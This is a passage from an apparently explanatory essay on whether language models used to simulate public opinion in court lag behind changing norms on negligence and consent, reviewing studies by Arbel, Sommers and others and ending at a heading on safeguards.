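In an invented case, a delivery van without a sensor for detecting cyclists injures someone. The share of delivery firms that fit these sensors has risen from 30% to 70% since the model's cutoff. A model that still assumes 30% would rate the firm's negligence about 4.9 points too low, nearly a quarter of the scale. A person with the same outdated belief would rate it about 2.5 points too low. At these rates, a person would have to be wrong about common practice by nearly 80 percentage points to make as large an error as the model makes when it is wrong by 40.

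The error in this case favours the firm over the injured cyclist. If a precaution has become less common since the cutoff, the model instead judges defendants by a stricter custom than the current one.

Nobody has tested this prediction directly. In both Jaeger's and Arbel's experiments, the case description states how common the precaution is, so the simulated jurors never had to supply the figure. A court would usually ask about conduct without giving a percentage. The model might then have only a vague estimate of how many firms fit sensors, which may influence its judgment less than a printed "90%". A number near the end of a short story is conspicuous, and a model may treat it as something the experimenter meant to be important. But the cost figures were just as conspicuous and had less effect, so prominence can't fully explain the percentage's influence.

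A model might also repeat a judgment from its training text, such as an old news report's view that sensors are an optional extra, without estimating how common sensors are. This would still be out of date, but giving the model the current share might not fully correct the answer. A court with reliable evidence of the current share would also need the model less, because it would already have the most useful information the model could provide about custom.

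### Which year's standard applies?

Courts judge negligence by the standard of care that applied at the time of the conduct, given what people then knew and did, even if the trial takes place years later. The English Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after a disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Doctors knew of this danger by the time of the appeal but not in 1947, so the court held that the hospital staff had not been negligent.

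Judges can find it hard to separate the date of the conduct from the date of the judgment. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", but the relevant price was that of March 1928. He had better evidence in four other tows that had taken shelter before the same gale, because their masters made that choice using the forecasts available at the time.

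Arbel asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a pre-pandemic model. Under this rule, the answer depends on when the accident happened. For an accident in 2019, a pre-pandemic model could be the better choice. Arbel makes a similar point in a footnote, which says that a model frozen in time can help show the attitudes of older generations. The footnote is about debates over originalism, but the same is true of an ordinary lawsuit that takes years to reach trial.

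If a model's training text includes reports of a danger that came to light after an accident, the model may judge the accident with hindsight and treat the danger as something everyone should have known about at the time. Models probably learn attitudes differently, because they tend to blend attitudes from many years of text, while a single well-reported discovery can be enough to teach them a fact.

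If the text in a model's corpus is five years old on average at the cutoff, and opinion moves steadily, a model with a cutoff of June 2026 reflects opinion from about mid-2021. The attitudes it reflects would suit a trial in late 2026 about an accident in mid-2021 fairly well, but they would be five years out of date for an accident in June 2026. A court could avoid hindsight by choosing a model whose cutoff matched the date of the accident, but the older text in its corpus would still leave the model about five years behind the standard it was supposed to apply.

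That choice is often impossible anyway, since developers withdraw most commercial models within a few years. A court could ask a current model how people saw the conduct in the year of the accident, but the tests of models writing as if from earlier periods suggest that the model might exaggerate how much those views differed from today's.

### A precaution that became common and then rare

Some precautions spread within weeks during the pandemic and later faded, so the date can matter a lot when judging whether someone was negligent. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend masks for healthy people in public until April 2020. In May 2021 it told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks in most indoor places, and in July it partly reversed that advice.

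The table below returns to the man who visited his aunt in a care home without a mask. The second column gives invented figures for the share of visitors who wore masks. The other columns apply the models' rate of 0.12 points per percentage point to two hypothetical models that ignore the date of the visit. One assumes that 40% of visitors wear masks, and the other assumes 75%.

| Date of the visit | Visitors wearing masks (invented) | Error if the model assumes 40% | Error if the model assumes 75% |
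|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 5% | 4.2 points too harsh | 8.5 points too harsh |
| January 2021 | 90% | 6.1 points too lenient | 1.8 points too lenient |
| January 2026 | 25% | 1.8 points too harsh | 6.1 points too harsh |

The same model can therefore be too harsh about one visit and too lenient about another a year later. If lawyers could choose between these models, one representing the family of a resident who fell ill would want the model that assumes 75%, whatever the date of the visit, and the visitor's lawyer would want the other.

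It is hard to guess which model is more realistic because the amount of writing about masks has varied so much over time. Text from many years would include a long period when hardly any visitors wore masks. But people wrote far more about masks in 2020 and 2021 than before or since, so a model might treat the custom of those two years as normal. Newer training text would correct this only slowly, because people rarely write about a precaution they stopped taking.

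A current model would probably handle the visit in January 2021 better than the table suggests. Much of what people wrote about masks that winter mentions the pandemic, so a question that gives the date should lead the model to the right period. The care home may also have had its own rules for visitors, or an official order may have required masks. A court could then rely on the rules or the order and would have less need to ask what most people did.

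The man's cough is harder to judge. Before 2020, many people with a slight cough would have visited a relative and thought little of it. Some presumably became more careful during the pandemic and stayed that way, while others went back to their old habits. A question about such a visit in 2026 contains no obvious clue to the period, and nobody announced when the custom changed or whether it changed back. If the model gives the view of 2015 or of 2021, the judge will have little reason to suspect that it is out of date.

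## What happens to judgments of consent when norms change?

The legal test for consent depends on the setting. A buyer who agreed to a sale because the seller lied can usually cancel it. A surgeon has to explain an operation's risks beforehand. British courts largely deferred to what responsible doctors chose to disclose until *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), and since then they have judged the explanation by what a reasonable patient would want to know. In sexual cases, consent can determine whether contact is lawful or rape. McJunkin (2026) describes consent as the main way American criminal law protects sexual autonomy, and notes that critics have long faulted the law for recognising consent even where common tactics have undermined that autonomy.

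Arbel's two studies of consent cover only sales. But #MeToo, Arbel's first example of a change that an old model would miss, concerns sexual conduct. Results about shop assistants and hidden fees may not apply to sexual conduct.

### How people judge consent given because of a lie

Legal theorists generally hold that a lie about something important to a person makes that person's consent invalid. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that most Americans disagree. In online surveys, participants read about someone who agreed to something because of a deliberate lie, then rated how fully the person had consented, from 0 to 100.

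| The lie | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| A man tells a sexual partner that he is unmarried | 77 |
| A homeowner tells buyers that a house has no termites | 73 |
| A surgeon tells a patient that insurance will cover an ankle operation | 67 |
| A man with HIV tells a sexual partner that he does not have it, and infects her | 49 |
| A man pretends to be his twin brother, the woman's sexual partner | 26 |

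Participants thought the liars had acted wrongly. They rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, but most still thought the woman had consented.

Sommers then tested why some lies seem to destroy consent and others don't. In one story, Steve orders a $50 toy for a charity because he needs to spend a little more to earn a free trip to Europe. In one version, the salesperson falsely says the purchase counts towards the trip. In the other, the salesperson says the toy is a bicycle, when it is a camera. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that Steve consented, and how much the subject of the lie mattered to him.

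Participants thought the lie about reward points mattered more (6.31 against 5.46), yet they saw more consent in that version (4.72 against 3.68). The same pattern appeared in stories about a tattoo and a medical demonstration. In the medical story, a volunteer wanted to help students learn. Participants thought he had consented less when the professor examined his ears instead of his abdomen than when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything.

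Sommers concludes that most people think a lie destroys consent when it changes what the person is agreeing to. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation requires a way to identify the essential features of an act without asking about consent. Otherwise, researchers will call a feature essential just because people think lying about it destroys consent.

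Ideas about what is essential can also change. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction of a man who had pierced his partner's condoms. It based its decision on fraud and treated the condom as separate from the sexual activity she had agreed to. In *R v Kirkpatrick* (2022), where a man had not worn the condom his partner insisted on, the court held that sex without a condom was a different activity from the one she had agreed to. The law's wording, "the sexual activity in question", had not changed. A model that learned mostly from older writing might still treat the condom as a side issue.

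### Arbel's simulated shoppers

Arbel gave the story about the toy to eight models, which answered as 202 invented people. Seven of the models judged that there was more consent when the lie was about reward points, as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments showed almost no difference.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lie about reward points | Lie about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: people | 4.72 | 3.68 |
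| Consent: models | 2.42 | 2.08 |
| How much it mattered: people | 6.31 | 5.46 |
| How much it mattered: models | 6.41 | 5.00 |

The models came close to people on how much each lie mattered but gave much lower ratings for consent. The middle of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned slightly towards saying that Steve had consented in the reward-points version, while the models' ratings leaned strongly against it. Even though the models got the order right, a judge who asked a model whether ordinary people would see consent in that version could get the opposite of the public's answer.

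The difference between the two lies was also only a third as large for models as for people, perhaps partly because ratings near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall.

Arbel argues that the models must have learned this pattern from ordinary people, because legal doctrine would predict the opposite order. Sommers's article gives a reason to doubt this. Judges have long distinguished a lie about the nature of an act, which leaves no consent, from a lie about a side matter, which often leaves consent in place. Critics have attacked this distinction for decades, but it is in the law books, and a model could have learned the order from them.

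### Hidden fees

Arbel's other study of consent concerned a consumer who discovers that a company charges $2.99 each time it processes a payment. The company had promised orally and in a flyer that there would be no fee, but the fine print allowed one. In an earlier study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, lay people and legally trained people rated how far the consumer consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Both groups rated enforceability highest, then consent, then fairness.

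All eight models reproduced this order. Lay and legally trained people also agree on it, so Arbel compared the size of the ratings to see which group the models resemble. Five models were closer to lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to resemble either group, at least five of the eight would be closer to lay people 36% of the time.

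The separate ratings are more informative. The models rated enforceability much as lay people did but considered the fee significantly less fair. Their average consent rating was about midway between the two groups, though with only eight models, the difference from lay people could be due to chance. It was not close to the very low consent ratings in the story about the toy.

Both sales studies compare models with one set of human answers, so neither can show whether attitudes to such lies have changed. But rules about fees have changed, including a federal rule that since May 2025 has required American sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. Consumers who get used to full prices may be less willing to say that someone consented to a charge in the fine print.

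### Attitudes to sexual conduct since 2017

Beginning in October 2017, millions of people used the #MeToo hashtag to describe sexual harassment and assault. Surveys since then show no steady trend. Gallup found that 69% of Americans considered sexual harassment a major problem at work in October 2017, up from 50% in 1998. By early 2019 the figure had fallen to 62%, mainly because the share among men had dropped from 66% to 53%.

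Some American attitudes moved against accusers within a year. In YouGov surveys for *The Economist*, the share of Americans who thought false accusations of sexual assault were a bigger problem than unreported or unpunished attacks rose from 13% in November 2017 to 18% in September 2018. The share who thought men should keep their jobs if they had harassed women at work 20 years earlier rose from 28% to 36%. In Australia, by contrast, a national survey found that the share who believed people commonly use accusations of sexual assault to get back at men fell from 42% in 2017 to 34% in 2021.

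A model that reflected American opinion in late 2017 would therefore have overstated concern about harassment in 2019. Newer models may have learned the movement's view better than the public's. But these surveys asked about harassment and accusations in general, not about whether there was consent in a particular encounter, which is closer to what a jury has to decide.

### A new law and a new reading of the same words

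When a legislature changes the definition of rape, a court using a language model can put the current text in the prompt. In July 2018 Sweden began to define rape by whether the other person took part voluntarily, so prosecutors no longer had to prove violence, a threat or the abuse of a vulnerable person. Sweden also created an offence of negligent rape for people who are grossly careless about whether the other person is willing. In November 2025 France redefined sexual assault, including rape, as any sexual act without consent. The French law requires consent to be free, informed, specific, given in advance and open to withdrawal, and forbids courts from inferring it from silence alone.

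Claude Haiku 4.5 is still in service, but its training data ends in July 2025, too early to include the new French definition. Giving the model the text would correct that omission, but the model would still lack information about how people now decide whether someone agreed freely and how they interpret hesitation.

Attitudes can also change while the statute stays the same. Under a 2003 statute, a defendant in England is not guilty of rape if he reasonably believed that the other person consented. Jurors in 2005 and 2025 would have applied the same test, but they might have disagreed about whether a man could reasonably interpret a lack of resistance as consent.

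American juries sometimes have even less guidance. Sommers reports that the criminal codes of 21 states do not define consent, although eight of those states punish sexual penetration without consent. When jurors at the comedian Bill Cosby's second trial asked for a definition, the judge told them that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". Where no statute defines consent, a model's answer would depend heavily on the attitudes it had learned.

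Court records are one possible source of those attitudes, and even recent judgments may contain old ones. *The Perfect Victim* (2023) analysed how Israeli judges discussed the credibility of complainants in sexual assault cases. In most of the statements, the judges found the complainant credible, but in some they did so because she showed no desire for revenge. This reasoning helps the complainant but reinforces the myth that women often invent accusations out of vengeance. According to *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022), rules that protect complainants in court restrict open victim-blaming to some extent, but writers can still suggest it through the details they emphasise. A model trained on such judgments may learn the myth even when the verdict reflects newer norms.

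### Tests of models on sexual cases

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked models whether someone consented to sex and compared their answers with the public's. The closest experiment, *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025), is about guilt. It gave a mock sexual assault trial to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying the defendant's race and social status, the number of accusers, and how long the complainant had waited to report the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). It compared the models' 2,304 responses with those of human mock jurors in a 2023 study.

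The models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for the human jurors, but they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the jurors. The models may have applied the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt more strictly. Models that are less likely than the public to judge that someone consented would therefore not necessarily convict more defendants.

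The effect of a reporting delay looks more like a lag behind changing norms. A longer delay made little difference to the human jurors, but the models rated guilt as less likely. Sun and colleagues suggest that #MeToo may have made jurors more understanding of complainants who wait years to come forward. The models' answers could reflect the old stereotype that a genuine victim reports at once.

The effect of the delay may instead reflect an assumption that memories fade, since it worked partly through the models' ratings of how strong the complainant's memory was. Sun and colleagues also chose a recent human study so that the people and the models would share a social climate. That suited their purpose, but it means that their experiment can't show how models respond once opinion has changed.

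Two other studies are less directly relevant. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) asked people and models to judge scenes of subtle sexism. The people who judged each scene were unanimous on 40% of the scenes, while GPT-4's three answers agreed on 58%. A single model can therefore appear certain about conduct that people disagree about. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared how four models handled requests ranging from factual questions about safe sex and consent to graphic role-play, but did not ask them to judge whether anyone had consented.

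### Why did the models see so little consent?

Arbel suspects that post-training lowered the consent ratings in the story about the toy. Developers train models to respect firm ethical boundaries, and consent is an obvious subject for caution. Such training might also teach a model to treat the salesperson's dishonesty as a reason to judge that there was no consent, whereas the people in Sommers's studies condemned liars but still judged that there was consent. Arbel calls this explanation speculative in one passage but in another attributes the low ratings to "safety alignment" without qualification.

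If the suspicion is right, the models were stricter than the public rather than older in outlook. There is little evidence about age, but in Sommers's experiment on the two kinds of lie, and in several of the other stories, older participants saw more consent than younger ones. If the generations differ in this way, a model that reflected an earlier public should have rated consent too high rather than too low. But Sommers warns that so many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. People may also come to see more consent as they age, whatever their generation.

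The low ratings do not rule out a lag, because post-training could lower the ratings by more than old text raises them. Suppose, with invented figures, that old text raises the rating for the reward-points lie by 0.5 points and post-training lowers it by 2.8. Applied to the human average of 4.72, these changes give 2.42, the figure Arbel found. If the developer later relaxed the caution added in post-training but kept the old text, the model's consent ratings would become too high.

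Arbel's results are mixed on whether post-training explains the models' caution about finding consent. When the models played a character, their ratings of how much a lie mattered became less extreme, but their consent ratings stayed below the human level. The caution therefore probably doesn't come only from the models' usual manner as assistants. But if post-training had taught models to deny consent whenever a seller lies, their ratings in the hidden-fee study should also have been much lower than lay people's.

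The wording of the question is another possible explanation. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models tend to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when rewording reverses what "no" means. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, this tendency appeared across models and ways of prompting them, but not in people. Sommers asked participants whether they agreed that "There was consent in this situation". A model that leans towards "no" would disagree too often, regardless of what it had learned about consent.

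The human figures may also be out of date. Sommers published them in 2020, and Arbel compared them with models from 2025. If Americans have since become less forgiving of dishonest sellers, the models' answers could be closer to present opinion than the comparison suggests. But opinion seems unlikely to have changed enough in so few years to explain the whole gap.

### How to tell the explanations apart

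The most direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training, which Arbel recommends in a footnote. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) made this kind of comparison for errors in decision-making and found little or no bias in models that had only been pretrained, but a good deal in versions tuned on instructions or human feedback. Those models are now old and the study did not cover consent, but researchers could apply the same design to consent using an open model such as OLMo 2.

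A model that has only gone through pretraining continues a text instead of answering a question. Researchers could give it Steve's story in a questionnaire filled in up to the rating, and record the probability it assigns to each number from 1 to 7. They could then average the numbers, weighted by probability, and compare the result with the human average. They should do the same for some questions unrelated to consent, because post-training can also change how a model uses a rating scale.

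Two cheaper checks would help. Researchers could reverse the statement to read "There was no consent in this situation" and survey the public again. The table shows the results to expect if a single cause explains most of the low ratings.

| Main cause | Consent ratings before post-training | Model's response to the reversed statement | New survey of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution from post-training | Close to the public's | Agrees | Similar to 2020 |
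| A tendency to answer "no" | Uncertain | Disagrees | Similar to 2020 |
| Old or legal training text | Already low | Agrees | Similar to 2020 |
| A stricter public since 2020 | Already low, if recent text reflects the change | Agrees | Less consent than in 2020 |

A version of the story in which the salesperson tells the truth would also be useful. Neither Sommers's experiment on the two kinds of lie nor Arbel's repetition of it included one. If models also gave an honest sale a low rating, the problem would be how they respond to the word "consent" or to the scale, not their attitude to lies.

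To study sexual consent, researchers could start with the stories Sommers has already used. Suppose a new survey put the rating for the woman deceived by the married man at 65, down from 77. A model that answered 76 would look out of date, while one that answered 30 would be stricter than the public was in either survey.

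## Is it a democratic fault for a legal tool to lag behind opinion?

An out-of-date model can lead a court to misjudge negligence or consent, but so can any bad evidence. The word "democratic" in "democratic lag" suggests a further fault, that the court would hold people to the views of a public that no longer exists. Arbel does not set out this argument in full, although the article's closing lines describe the promise of the reasonable person standard as "law speaking in the voice of those it governs". One way to complete the argument is:

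1. Some legal standards have authority partly because they rest on what ordinary people think.
2. The people whose views count are those whom the law governs now.
3. An out-of-date model presents the views of an earlier public as current.
4. A court that relies on it therefore claims public support that it may not have.

The evidence that models fall behind in this way is still thin. If they do, whether that is a democratic fault depends on why ordinary people's views should carry weight in court at all. Arbel gives several reasons. People are more likely to trust law they understand, and they can keep a check on courts only if they understand what the courts are doing. They also know things from daily life that officials do not.

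Not all of these reasons require current opinion, since what an earlier public knew about ladders or icy pavements may still be useful. But people can't adjust their behaviour to expectations they have never encountered, so applying old expectations to them is unfair, whether or not it is undemocratic.

### Descriptive, normative and mixed standards

Arbel sorts legal tests of reasonableness into descriptive, normative and mixed ones. The test of how an unsophisticated consumer would read a debt collector's letter is descriptive. The Hand formula and many constitutional tests are normative, because they depend on efficiency or rights. Negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts are mixed.

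A lag can do the most damage to a descriptive test, because nothing else in the test would correct it. Suppose that most shoppers now take "made from natural fruit" to mean that a juice has no artificial flavours, but an out-of-date model indicates that most do not. A judge who relied on the model would be wrong about how shoppers understand the label. That is a factual error and hardly a democratic fault, because the law protects shoppers from deception whatever they would vote for.

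The democratic argument fits the mixed standards better. When a court says that a careful visitor would have stayed away from a care home, it is partly enforcing what the community expects of its members. If that expectation comes from an earlier community, the court is mistaken about what people now expect and is also enforcing the norms of the wrong community. A judge who notices can correct for this, since a mixed standard leaves room for judgment about what people ought to do. But if the judge also asks the model what people ought to do, that answer may be just as outdated.

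A lag matters least for normative tests, though it can still mislead. For these tests, Arbel suggests using models to expose courts' hidden value choices. If a court rules that no reasonable person would have felt coerced by a police search, but a model's simulation of community members indicates that they would have, the court should admit that it is making a choice about values. An out-of-date model could show a conflict between the court and the community that no longer exists, or miss a new one.

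### If reasonableness is not a statistic

Some scholars would reject the argument's first premise. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, ask whether the law should define reasonableness by an ethical commitment, such as welfare or equal freedom, or by what people are observed to do or believe. They conclude that only the ethical definitions are logically acceptable, a result they call "radical but inescapable." If they are right, what most visitors to care homes do has no authority even when the information is current, so a lag doesn't matter.

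One difficulty with defining reasonableness by majority opinion is that majority opinions can conflict. Suppose a driver was careless only if he was going too fast and could have seen the child in time. Of three people, one accepts both points, one accepts only that he was going too fast, and one accepts only that he could have seen the child in time. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also thinks he was not careless. The majority view then depends on which question the court asks, and newer training text would not change that.

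Other scholars give public opinion some role. Tobia (2018) uses both experiments and normative argument to defend reasonableness as a hybrid, partly statistical and partly prescriptive. Jaeger argues that beliefs about other people's conduct do inform the standard in negligence cases, and should. On a hybrid view, a tool's lag matters in proportion to the weight given to the statistical part. If a standard gave equal weight to usual practice and to the ideal, a 10-point error about usual practice would move the standard by 5 points.

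Miller and Perry's position also concerns how courts should define the standard more than how verdicts are reached. Jaeger's mock jurors paid close attention to how many companies took a precaution. As long as the people who decide cases do this, an outdated belief about common practice can affect the result, even if the best theory would give it no weight.

### Why originalism is a poor comparison

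Arbel draws a comparison with originalism, the view that a legal text, usually a constitution, keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Pruss and Allen (2025) explain in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that most textualists read statutes the same way, looking for the ordinary meaning of the words at enactment. Both methods, like an out-of-date model, apply an earlier public's understanding to the present public.

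Originalists defend their choice of date, usually by arguing that representatives approved the words as people then understood them and that a later public can amend the text. Critics can reply that many of the people governed had no vote at the time. Both sides are arguing about a political decision made on a known date. A company, by contrast, sets a training cutoff to suit its data collection and release schedule. No legislature approved the training text, and voters can't amend it. The views in the text also come from many different years, so the cutoff does not date them.

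The comparison also leaves out how the word "reasonable" works in a law. A legislature that required "reasonable care" in 1950 may well have meant care that is reasonable given the circumstances of each case, including the customs at the time. The conduct required could then change while the meaning of the phrase stayed the same. An originalist who reads the phrase this way has no reason to use a model from 2019 to judge an accident in 2026. Much of negligence law also has no enacted text to interpret, because judges developed the rules case by case.

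*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is a closer parallel. The US Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids firing people because of their sex, protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that an employer that fires someone for being gay or transgender is punishing traits or actions it would accept in someone of a different sex. He wrote that the law applies even if the legislators of 1964 did not expect this result. Justice Alito replied in dissent that if every American living in 1964 had been surveyed, it would have been hard to find anyone who read the law that way.

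Both justices were looking for what the law meant in 1964, but they disagreed about whether the public's expectations that year were part of that meaning. Pruss and Allen argue that no empirical method can settle such a dispute. A model trained only on text from before 1965 might have confirmed Alito's guess about the survey, but it could not have shown that the survey mattered. An ordinary current model would have been the wrong tool because most of its training text is too recent.

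### Other sources that age

Courts already use many sources that lag behind public opinion, so it matters what a judge would consult instead of a model. Dictionaries are often old, but they print their dates, and most words change slowly. A bigger problem is that judges can choose among definitions, and critics accuse them of "shopping" for the one they want. Pruss and Allen cite the Florida judge who struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport in 2022. The judge found two meanings of "sanitation", cleaning things and keeping them clean, and chose the first, which excluded masks.

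Courts follow precedent to treat like cases alike, and they do not usually present an old decision as a report of current opinion. A decision also gives reasons that a later court can examine and reject, as British courts did when they stopped deferring to doctors about which risks to disclose to patients.

A judge's own sense of what is ordinary has no date attached. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), Judge Kimba Wood ruled without a jury that no reasonable person would have thought a television advertisement seriously offered a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points, although Pepsi had aimed the advertisement at teenagers. Arbel cites research in which people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a prudent person. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit has admitted that federal judges are "not necessarily good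 proxies" for unsophisticated consumers.

Regulators can lag further behind public opinion than any current model does. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims. To judge whether consumers expect virtually every part of such a product to be American or only most of it, the commission relied on a survey about 25 years old. New surveys are slow and expensive. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a federal survey, and an agency surveying ten or more people must first get approval, which involves a 60-day period for public comment.

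A model that lagged by seven years would still be much more recent than that survey. But a survey has a known date and sample, so a reader can judge how much to discount it. Arbel asked GPT-4.5 a similar question about a bicycle assembled in California with a Chinese frame and American wheels and gears. The model answered with high confidence that "made in the USA" would be misleading. That agrees with the Commission's rule, which requires "all or virtually all" of a product to be American. The model may have repeated the rule, in which case its answer would seem current but depend partly on the old survey.

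Juries come closest to the present public, because courts draw them from current local residents. Arbel points out that most disputes never reach a jury, and that lawyers influence who serves and what jurors hear. Juries are also small. If 57% of the public hold a view and courts pick twelve jurors at random for each case, about 58% of juries will have a majority who hold that view, 20% will split evenly, and 22% will have a majority who hold the opposite view. A model that always puts support at 43% would be wrong about the majority every time. Jurors' errors also vary from case to case, while every court that consults the same outdated model makes the same error.

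### Delay and minorities

Being slow to follow opinion is sometimes a merit. Americans' opposition to immigration, for example, peaked in 2024 and then quickly subsided. A model that averaged many years of opinion would barely have reflected the peak. If a legal standard had depended on public feeling about immigrants, using such a model would have protected them from a brief majority.

The same delay would have harmed gay couples during the decades when support for same-sex marriage was rising, by prolonging the effect of an older majority's disapproval. Arbel cites feminist scholars who have shown that the supposedly neutral "reasonable person" was often a reasonable man in practice. A model trained on older text could bring back some of that bias after public opinion had changed.

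Constitutional rights also slow majorities down, but by design. They specify what the majority may not do, and a court that enforces them has to give reasons. A lagging tool instead protects whichever groups older writers happened to view more favourably than people do now. Arbel accepts that courts must often resist majority opinion to protect minorities. Courts can do that more honestly with an accurate estimate of current opinion, because they then know they are departing from it and can explain why.

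### Would an up-to-date model have democratic authority?

Pruss and Allen deny that a judge could rest a decision on a language model's output, even if the model could reproduce a representative survey of the public, because the US Constitution and legal tradition give judges the duty to decide cases. A judge who handed the final decision to a poll, or to a model standing in for one, would get rid of personal bias but neglect that duty, as would a judge who flipped a coin.

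In a 2020 hearing, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the most useful way to find the natural meaning of a statute might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen reply that this would replace the court's judgment with the speakers' combined judgments and all their biases. Using a language model would add the design choices of a few unelected engineers.

A jury is a small crowd whose judgment does decide cases, but its authority comes only partly from its resemblance to the public. Jurors also hear the evidence and both sides' arguments, discuss the case, and take responsibility for a verdict under oath. People who posted their opinions online did none of this, and they did not know that a court might use what they wrote.

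The critique is strongest when a court asks a model for the verdict itself, such as whether a visitor was negligent. It is weaker when the court asks how many people would have stayed at home with a cough, because the court still makes the decision. Pruss and Allen dislike the whole practice, but they expect judges to use models as flawed evidence of ordinary meaning and ask judges to treat that evidence as no more definitive than a dictionary.

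Newer training text can make a model better evidence of public opinion, but it can't give the model a right to decide. A court that treats a model's old answer as weak evidence risks an ordinary factual mistake. The fault becomes democratic when the court justifies its ruling by saying that the public agrees, when it was an earlier public that agreed.

### When people learn norms from models

A lag is harder to define if models influence the public opinion they are measured against. People now ask chatbots how to treat colleagues, children and partners, and some presumably adopt the norms in the answers. If they then act and write accordingly, the next model will learn those norms as public opinion.

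In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose information about the original human writing. Developers can filter out machine-written pages, but not a chatbot's influence on what a person sincerely writes. Nobody knows how strong that influence is. Most of the studies Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review measure willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people acting on advice without checking it. The influence may also be weaker where people use different models or distrust them.

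Machine-written text can keep old norms in circulation too. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes how people and automated filters choose which generated text to publish and keep, so that later models learn from a record that earlier ones have already altered. According to work cited in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), models avoid collapse if developers keep the old text and add each new generation to it. But the older text that prevents collapse also makes the model's picture of opinion lag.

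Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when a loop between people and a model would entrench a false belief. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and forms an opinion. The AI system combines everyone's opinions and reports the result back. People treat this report as independent evidence, although their own opinions are part of it, so they count those opinions twice. The next report repeats the error. The group fails to settle on the truth if

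*number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1*

Trust of 1 means treating another's opinion as equal to one's own. With 100 people, the threshold is trust of just over 0.1 in both directions. At or below it, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and that people can check facts for themselves.

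They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people, and another copy playing an expert who summarised the group's views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one extreme. But copies of one small model probably agree more easily than people do, and these copies received no new evidence from outside.

In their third test, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real chats between about 167,000 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If newer models feed users' ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, it did so at all three version changes they could test. Overall, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual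 heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why variety dropped. Users may only have found new uses for the chatbot, which could narrow the range of concepts without any change of opinion.

Later experiments tested shorter-term influence. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) had people debate a controversial topic with a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Their opinions shifted slightly, while the chatbot's answers changed substantially. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, or to read a fixed AI-written reply. Conversation temporarily moved people's priorities towards more personal values. Neither experiment followed the changes into a later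 model's training, so the full loop remains untested.

A loop could slow changes in norms without locking them in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose personal assistants learn their values and pull them back towards the values they used to hold. When circumstances change steadily, a person trails behind by

*lag = (1 ÷ person's learning rate) × (1 + assistant's influence ÷ assistant's learning rate)*

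At the paper's default settings, the person's learning rate is 0.05, the assistant's is 0.1, and the assistant's influence is 0.1. The person lags by 40 simulation steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant learned at a fifth of its default rate, the lag would be 120 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues also model institutions that follow public opinion, and call the result "double stagnation". When people change their views more slowly, institutions change more slowly too, which gives people less reason to change. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, norms move at half the speed of outside change without assistants and at a third with them. These results come from equations and simulations, with no human data. The model also assumes a best set of values for people to catch up with, which is what people dispute when norms change.

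A court would find it harder to detect a lag if a model's answers influenced public opinion. Suppose that 57% of people approve of something and a widely used model puts approval at 43%. If enough people came to share the outlook in the model's answers, real approval could fall to 43%. A new survey would then show no lag, and a judge who relied on the model would be following present opinion that the model had helped to produce.

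## How can the lag be measured and reduced?

A model can lag because opinion has changed since its training cutoff, or because older text outweighs newer text in what it has learned. Most remedies deal with only one of these causes. Arbel briefly proposes labelling each model with its cutoff, keeping models away from subjects where attitudes are changing fast, and retraining or tuning models where necessary.

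### Arbel's safeguards

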